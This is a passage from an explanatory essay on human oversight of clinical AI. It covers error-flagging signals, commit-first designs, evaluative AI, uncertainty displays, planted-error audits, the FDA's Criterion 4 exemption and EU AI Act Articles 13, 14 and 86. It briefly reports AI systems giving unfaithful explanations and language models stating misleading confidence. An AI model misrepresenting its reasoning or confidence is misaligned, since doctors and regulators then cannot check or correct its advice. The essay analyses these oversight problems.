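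The selection works only if the signal predicts errors or serious harm and does not depend on how convincing the explanation is. Useful signals might include a missing blood test, a patient unlike those in the training data, or a kind of case in which earlier audits found mistakes. A hospital could also require checks based on potential harm, such as an allergy check for every antibiotic, however confident the system was.

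A few random checks of unflagged recommendations are still necessary, because nobody would otherwise learn which errors the signal misses. But these checks give limited reassurance. If 50 of them find no errors, the true error rate among unflagged recommendations could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence.

### Committing to a view first

Software can require doctors to enter their own diagnosis before it shows the AI's. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, for example by having them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs, but gave the worst ratings to those that reduced over-reliance most. A hospital that chooses software based on staff preferences could therefore pick a design that does less to prevent over-reliance.

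Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people stubborn. In a 2022 study by Fogliato and colleagues of 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Committing first also takes extra time on every case. It seems best suited to decisions where following wrong advice does more harm than ignoring good advice, and it at least produces a record of disagreements that the hospital can learn from.

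### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, proposed a larger change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He argues that when a system recommends an answer and then justifies it, the user can only accept or reject it, whereas people usually make hard decisions by comparing several possibilities. In his "evaluative AI", the user chooses which possibilities to consider, and the system supplies evidence for and against each one without recommending any.

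For the man with the letter, the doctor might enter "pulmonary embolism" and "pneumonia". For pulmonary embolism, the system could list his recent flight and his pain on breathing in as evidence for a clot, and his fever and cough as evidence against one. She might then notice that the family doctor's guess is not evidence. In this format, the system that highlighted only the praise in a film review would also have had to show the review's negative verdict.

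There is still little evidence for Miller's proposal. Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of it in 2024 on estimates of house prices. People decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than when it gave them a recommendation, but they also ignored somewhat more good advice. Weighing several options takes longer than reading one answer, and a doctor who never thinks of the right diagnosis won't ask for evidence about it. The poor performance of radiologists given a list of five diagnoses doesn't show whether the proposal works, because the model chose the options and wrote a short justification for each.

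The system could also leave the penicillin letter out of both columns. If the evidence consists of feature scores instead of facts about the patient, the scores must also be faithful.

### Showing uncertainty

Six of the 14 intensive-care staff wanted to know how certain the system was or whether its prediction might be biased. A display of uncertainty takes only a second to read, and the traffic-light ratings improved physicians' scores in the trial with planted errors. But the display has to be accurate, and in the study by Mayne and colleagues, language models stated misleading levels of confidence.

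A hospital can test this by collecting the cases that the system marked as 90% certain and counting how many it got right. A system that passes may still be wrong about particular groups. The classifier that relied on the scanner marker could be well calibrated at its own hospital, where the marker does predict pneumonia. Its 87% for the woman in the ward bed would then look trustworthy, but the same figure would be unreliable at a hospital that used the scanner differently.

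### Planting known errors

A hospital could measure how many of an AI's errors its staff catch by inserting some on purpose. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did something similar in 2013, without AI. They added 100 mammograms, half showing cancer, to a breast-screening clinic's normal workload over several months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half the cases had cancer. People evidently miss a larger share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. Trials in which half of the AI's advice is wrong may therefore make doctors look more vigilant than they would be with a system that rarely fails.

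Measuring how often staff catch planted errors takes time, because small samples give imprecise estimates. If staff catch 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly lie between 46% and 74%. Planted errors also take up staff time, and the software must withdraw each one before it can affect a patient's care. The planted errors should include mistakes that doctors tend to share. Otherwise a hospital would measure how well its staff catch obvious errors and learn little about the ones most likely to get through.

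### The FDA's exemption for reviewable software

A 2016 US law exempts decision support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information and support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. Under Criterion 4, it must also let the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

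The chest X-ray classifier can never qualify, because it analyses an image. Neither can software that advises patients directly. A tool that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history might avoid device regulation. For Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the intended use, users and patients;
- the inputs the software needs, how to obtain them and why they matter;
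- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs.

The agency also warns against overloading the user and wants the most important information first. Its guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the criterion in other ways.

Urgent uses fail Criterion 4 because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. A tool that estimates the risk of future heart problems could go unregulated, but one that predicts heart problems in the next 24 hours could not. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by FDA staff, explain that the agency removed urgency from its reading of Criterion 3 but still considers it under Criterion 4. The FDA also considers how automated the software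 is. It defines automation bias to include both following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. A professional could make the second error if the software doesn't mention a patient's allergy.

In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and discloses a good deal about it, but does not adequately disclose which inputs it uses, whether the training and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced a recommendation. The professional therefore can't review the basis for the recommendation, and the software counts as a device.

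A plausible but unfaithful explanation should fail for the same reason, since it would not identify the variables that influenced the recommendation. But the FDA does not describe a test for whether the stated basis matches what the model did. It mentions usability testing, which could show that doctors understand an explanation without showing that it is true. The FDA does not review exempt software before it goes on sale, so a false explanation could help a product avoid the review most likely to reveal that the explanation is false.

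The gap matters more for a language model that writes its reasons in prose than for software that applies a published guideline step by step, because that software can display the steps it actually follows. If the explanation for one recommendation were false, the doctor would still have the validation results and the description of the data, which could help her judge whether the product suits her patients.

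### Which medical systems the EU AI Act reaches

The European Union's AI Act puts its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Article 6, as shown in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives two routes into that category. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and the pricing of health insurance (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission also counts software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for preventive screening, but not software that only identifies people who need it.

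The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed most of these duties. The table uses the dates in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

| System | Articles 13 and 14 apply from | Right to an explanation under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray classifier that needs outside assessment as a medical device | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
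| Health insurance pricing | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Eligibility for public screening | 2 December 2027 | Yes |

Neither route would probably cover a general chatbot that a doctor consults on her own initiative. Older products may also be exempt for years. A company that lawfully sold a model before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new obligations as long as its design stays the same, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

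The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. The amending regulation lets the Commission limit duties under the AI Act where product law already gives equal protection. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing (2026).

### What Articles 13, 14 and 86 require

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain an output. A product that gives no explanation could therefore comply, but one with an unfaithful heat map arguably could not, because a hospital can't interpret an output properly from a false account of it. The instructions must also be correct, so if a developer wrote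 that the map shows what the model used, a regulator could test that claim. But Article 13 doesn't set a measure of faithfulness, and a regulator who checked only whether hospitals found the map clear could pass an unfaithful one.

In the European Commission's text, *Article 14* on human oversight requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements match several of the conditions for a real check. Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies how much time they must have for checking.

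A warning about automation bias could satisfy the AI Act's wording on awareness of the bias even if the explanation beside it made over-reliance worse. Even a 20-hour course did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the law's focus on providers, the companies that develop the systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. An unfaithful explanation is harder to defend under the wider duty to make oversight effective, particularly if tests show that it hides errors, but someone would have to run those tests.

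Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* requires the deployer to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the "main elements of the decision". The right covers most of Annex III but not systems that are high-risk only as medical devices, so the woman in the ward bed could not use it to ask about her X-ray. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not postpone it. But the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether patients can rely on the right before then.

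The explanation must be "clear and meaningful", but the article does not expressly require it to match the model's computation. A hospital might meet the duty by explaining how its staff used a triage score, without describing how the software produced it. The consumer organisation BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An explanation that does not match the computation would not do this. Suppose triage software ranks a patient low because she arrived on foot, but the hospital tells her the reason was her low pain score. Even if she proved that a nurse had recorded the score wrongly, the software would still rank her low.
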